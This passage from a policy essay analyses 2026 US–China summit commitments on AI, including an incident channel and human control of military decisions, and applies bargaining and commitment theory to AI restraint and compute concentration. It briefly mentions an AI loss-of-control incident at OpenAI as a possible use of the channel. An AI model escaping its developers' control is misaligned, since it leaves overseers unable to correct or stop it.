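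That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Some of them want much more than pacing. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would apply to incumbents and newcomers alike, whereas pacing would let companies build frontier AI if they met certain conditions, so much depends on who writes those conditions. Newcomers could testify on a bill before Congress passed it. If Congress instead adopted standards that the six signatories had worked out in their own meetings, newcomers would have to meet conditions set by the companies they hoped to displace.

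## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

President Trump refused to slow American AI development while China was competing, but in 2026 he met Xi Jinping, China's leader, three times and discussed AI with him. A truce would weaken the fear that is supposed to push each country towards consolidation. It could also let both governments protect the companies that already hold the most computing power.

### Beijing in May and Washington in September

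Trade dominated the Beijing meeting. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028. It also promised to address shortages of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China's commerce ministry announced that both countries would cut some tariffs, but Fortune (2026) noted that the White House did not mention tariffs.

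The fact sheet does not mention AI, and neither do the Chinese foreign ministry's two accounts, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). But Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the leaders agreed to start government talks on AI, the first since May 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

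Trump brought American company heads into the official talks and asked each to introduce themselves to Xi. Nvidia's Jensen Huang boarded the presidential plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Huang's presence is therefore weak evidence of a bargain over chips.

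After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Both items appear in the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

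The two sides also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Washington extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and the truce began when both shelved these measures. The American fact sheet also lists large Chinese purchases of coal, which the Chinese list leaves out.

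The summit did little to change Trump's view of AI. Before it, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Within a week of Xi's departure, he was rejecting calls to cooperate, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

### Shenzhen in November

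The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, and lasted about an hour. The leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations, and Trump said that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The meetings left several trade disputes open. The tariff cuts still had no start date, and Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers. China had suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses, but the suspension was due to end in late November, according to NDTV.

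China published an account of the meeting immediately. The White House did not, and the American version comes mostly from interviews and a press briefing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covers a second commitment, on military AI. The table compares both commitments with the September agreement.

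| Commitment | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump: both leaders agreed to "joint guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks; no mention of guardrails |
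| Military decisions (November) | Bessent: both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved | Xi: AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military use |

The incident channel is the firmest of these commitments because both governments put it in writing, but they have not said which incidents it covers. It might cover a loss of control like OpenAI's in July, or only cross-border attacks. The promised "exchange" may not have involved technical experts. The Korea Times wrote that it probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen.

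Trump's guardrails are even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Greek edition of HuffPost. On the day he met Xi, he had told the assembled leaders that he opposed any "robust regulation" of AI, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports.

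No written statement from the talks includes the military commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even Bessent's version depends heavily on how "major" and "involved" are interpreted. A commander is involved whether they study a plan for an hour or have ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their enemies. That gives each side a reason to interpret the commitment loosely.

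Trump and Xi could fill in some of these details at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What each leader can accept at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the officials, legislators, companies and voters at home who could block the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements that would be accepted at home the leader's "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

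A small win-set can help a leader, who may get a better offer by truthfully saying that the legislature would reject the current one. But if the win-set is too small, no agreement is possible. A leader may also make a promise in good faith that opponents at home then block.

The American export rule on rented computing power, which BIS released three days before the Shenzhen meeting, could be a move in such a game, meant to satisfy critics at home and so give Trump more freedom to be friendly in Shenzhen. James Chen, a specialist in diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taiwan, sees the dispute over chips as a power struggle inside the administration, and his explanation fits the timing better. The rule followed the Nvidia scandal. Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, telling reporters that "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there", and a president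 who had planned the rule as a trade-off would probably have avoided the week of the summit.

Either way, Trump had less to offer Xi on chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi's published remarks two days later did not mention chips. NDTV quoted Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that "Trump is Xi's best option", because Beijing thinks the pressure for controls comes from others in Washington.

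Xi has constraints too. Chinese officials have restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them. Offering more chips is therefore a weaker concession than it seems, and may not win Trump much cooperation on AI safety. Putnam's idea is harder to apply to China in detail, because outsiders can rarely see who in Beijing could stop Xi from accepting a deal.

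Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January, the month the trade truce expires. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks Beijing would treat it as a red line.

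Trump can set up an incident channel or make an informal promise about guardrails without a vote in Congress. But if Congress passed the MATCH Act over his objections, China could reasonably conclude that his promises did not bind the United States.

The election may have made a safety agreement easier to defend at home, even though it made chip sales harder to defend. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Democrats who agree with her have little reason to oppose guardrails unless the deal also gives China better chips. Chinese farm purchases are the simplest part of a deal for Trump, since they help voters in agricultural states, where his party lost ground, and do not hurt American AI companies.

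### Why an AI promise is hard to believe

Leaders who can get a deal accepted at home still have to convince each other that they will keep it. In 1995 James Fearon, another political scientist, explained how rational governments can end up at war even though a deal would leave both better off. One cause is the commitment problem. If one country is about to become much stronger, it cannot easily guarantee that it won't use that strength later, so the other may prefer to fight while it still can.

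Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. The weakening country could fight now, with an even chance of winning everything and a cost of 1. Fighting is then worth

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If it waits a year, the other country will be so strong that it can expect only 0.1 a year from then on. Even if it received everything in the first year, waiting would be worth

1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

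so it fights. If the stronger country promised 0.4 a year instead, and kept the promise, waiting would be worth 4.6 to the weaker one and 5.4 to the stronger. Both would do better than by fighting. But once the stronger country is strong, it gains by giving only 0.1.

Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to advanced AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider a future in which the United States gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way on every issue indefinitely. They doubt this is technically possible, but fear of it could still tempt China to attack or sabotage American AI projects first. They therefore ask how Washington could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival.

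They warn that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and more powerful, and that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has only two years left in office.

A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't help much either, because a government that planned to exploit its advantage would pay the same amount to avoid being attacked first.

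Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, an arrangement in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it behaved as agreed. The assets would have to be worth more than what the United States could gain by breaking its promise, and that gain might be enormous. A still stronger guarantee would be to build AI systems that are incapable of helping to subjugate other countries or that reliably refuse to, though nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country.

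A promise need not be perfectly credible to prevent a conflict. In the example above, the weaker country would wait if it thought the stronger one was at least 78 per cent likely to keep its promise to give it 0.4. It would need less reassurance if it was unsure whether the balance of power would change. If it expected to keep half of the annual total without a change, it would wait even with no promise, as long as it thought a change was less than about 42 per cent likely. Patell and Guest make the same point in general terms, and add that a rival may also expect to catch up later.

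The commitments announced in September and November carry no penalties or inspections. Patell and Guest would call private assurances like these "cheap talk", although they think regular meetings can lead to commitments that demand more of each country. The trade truce is more credible because each country can punish the other. China can withhold rare earths, and the United States can withhold chips and raise tariffs. Neither country has tied those threats to its promises about AI. Such threats might not deter a country with a decisive advantage, since it might no longer need the other's goods.

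A promise to keep humans in military decisions is especially hard to check, because satellite images can show a new data centre but not whether an officer or a program chose a target.

### What a truce could do to computing power

A lasting truce could remove some of the pressure to consolidate. If Washington sold China more AI chips and Beijing let them in, smaller Chinese developers could buy them without needing official favour or waiting for Huawei's chips. In the United States, company heads would find it harder to use the threat from China to oppose antitrust cases and regulation.

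There is little sign of this so far. The trade truce is more than a year old, yet the largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, invested over 80 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, just before the truce. This suggests that competition for customers drives most of the build-out. But it is only weak evidence of what a broader truce would do, because the existing one covers trade and both countries continued to compete in AI. Bessent said that American companies still had to keep their lead, and that the military commitment had "nothing to do with competition".

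A truce could also protect the companies that are already ahead. For example, Trump and Xi could agree on Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, in which American hyperscalers take over Chinese demand for rented computing power. Beijing could accept this if it chose the Chinese customers while Washington chose the sellers. Each government would then have a say in the other's market, and newcomers in both countries would need official approval to take part.

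Trump has said that he wants more computing power at home. On 20 November he told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and that he wanted to sell China only "older chips". But three days later his Commerce Department announced the agreement that lets American companies operate data centres in Qatar, so his statement about data centres is poor evidence of what the government will do. In Shenzhen, neither side announced any agreement on chips.

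Inspections could favour large owners too. If the two countries agreed to verify limits on AI, they would have to know who held computing power and how it was being used. Inspectors would find it easier to check a few large operators that keep detailed records than hundreds of small ones. Officials might then restrict large clusters to approved companies for the sake of safety, even though the race had slowed. Patell and Guest do not propose this, and neither government has offered the other inspections.

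American company heads joined the official talks in Beijing, and many attended the state banquet in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Smaller developers had no comparable chance to tell either president what they would need from an agreement. There is no evidence that the company heads received computing power, or a promise of it, in return for supporting the truce.
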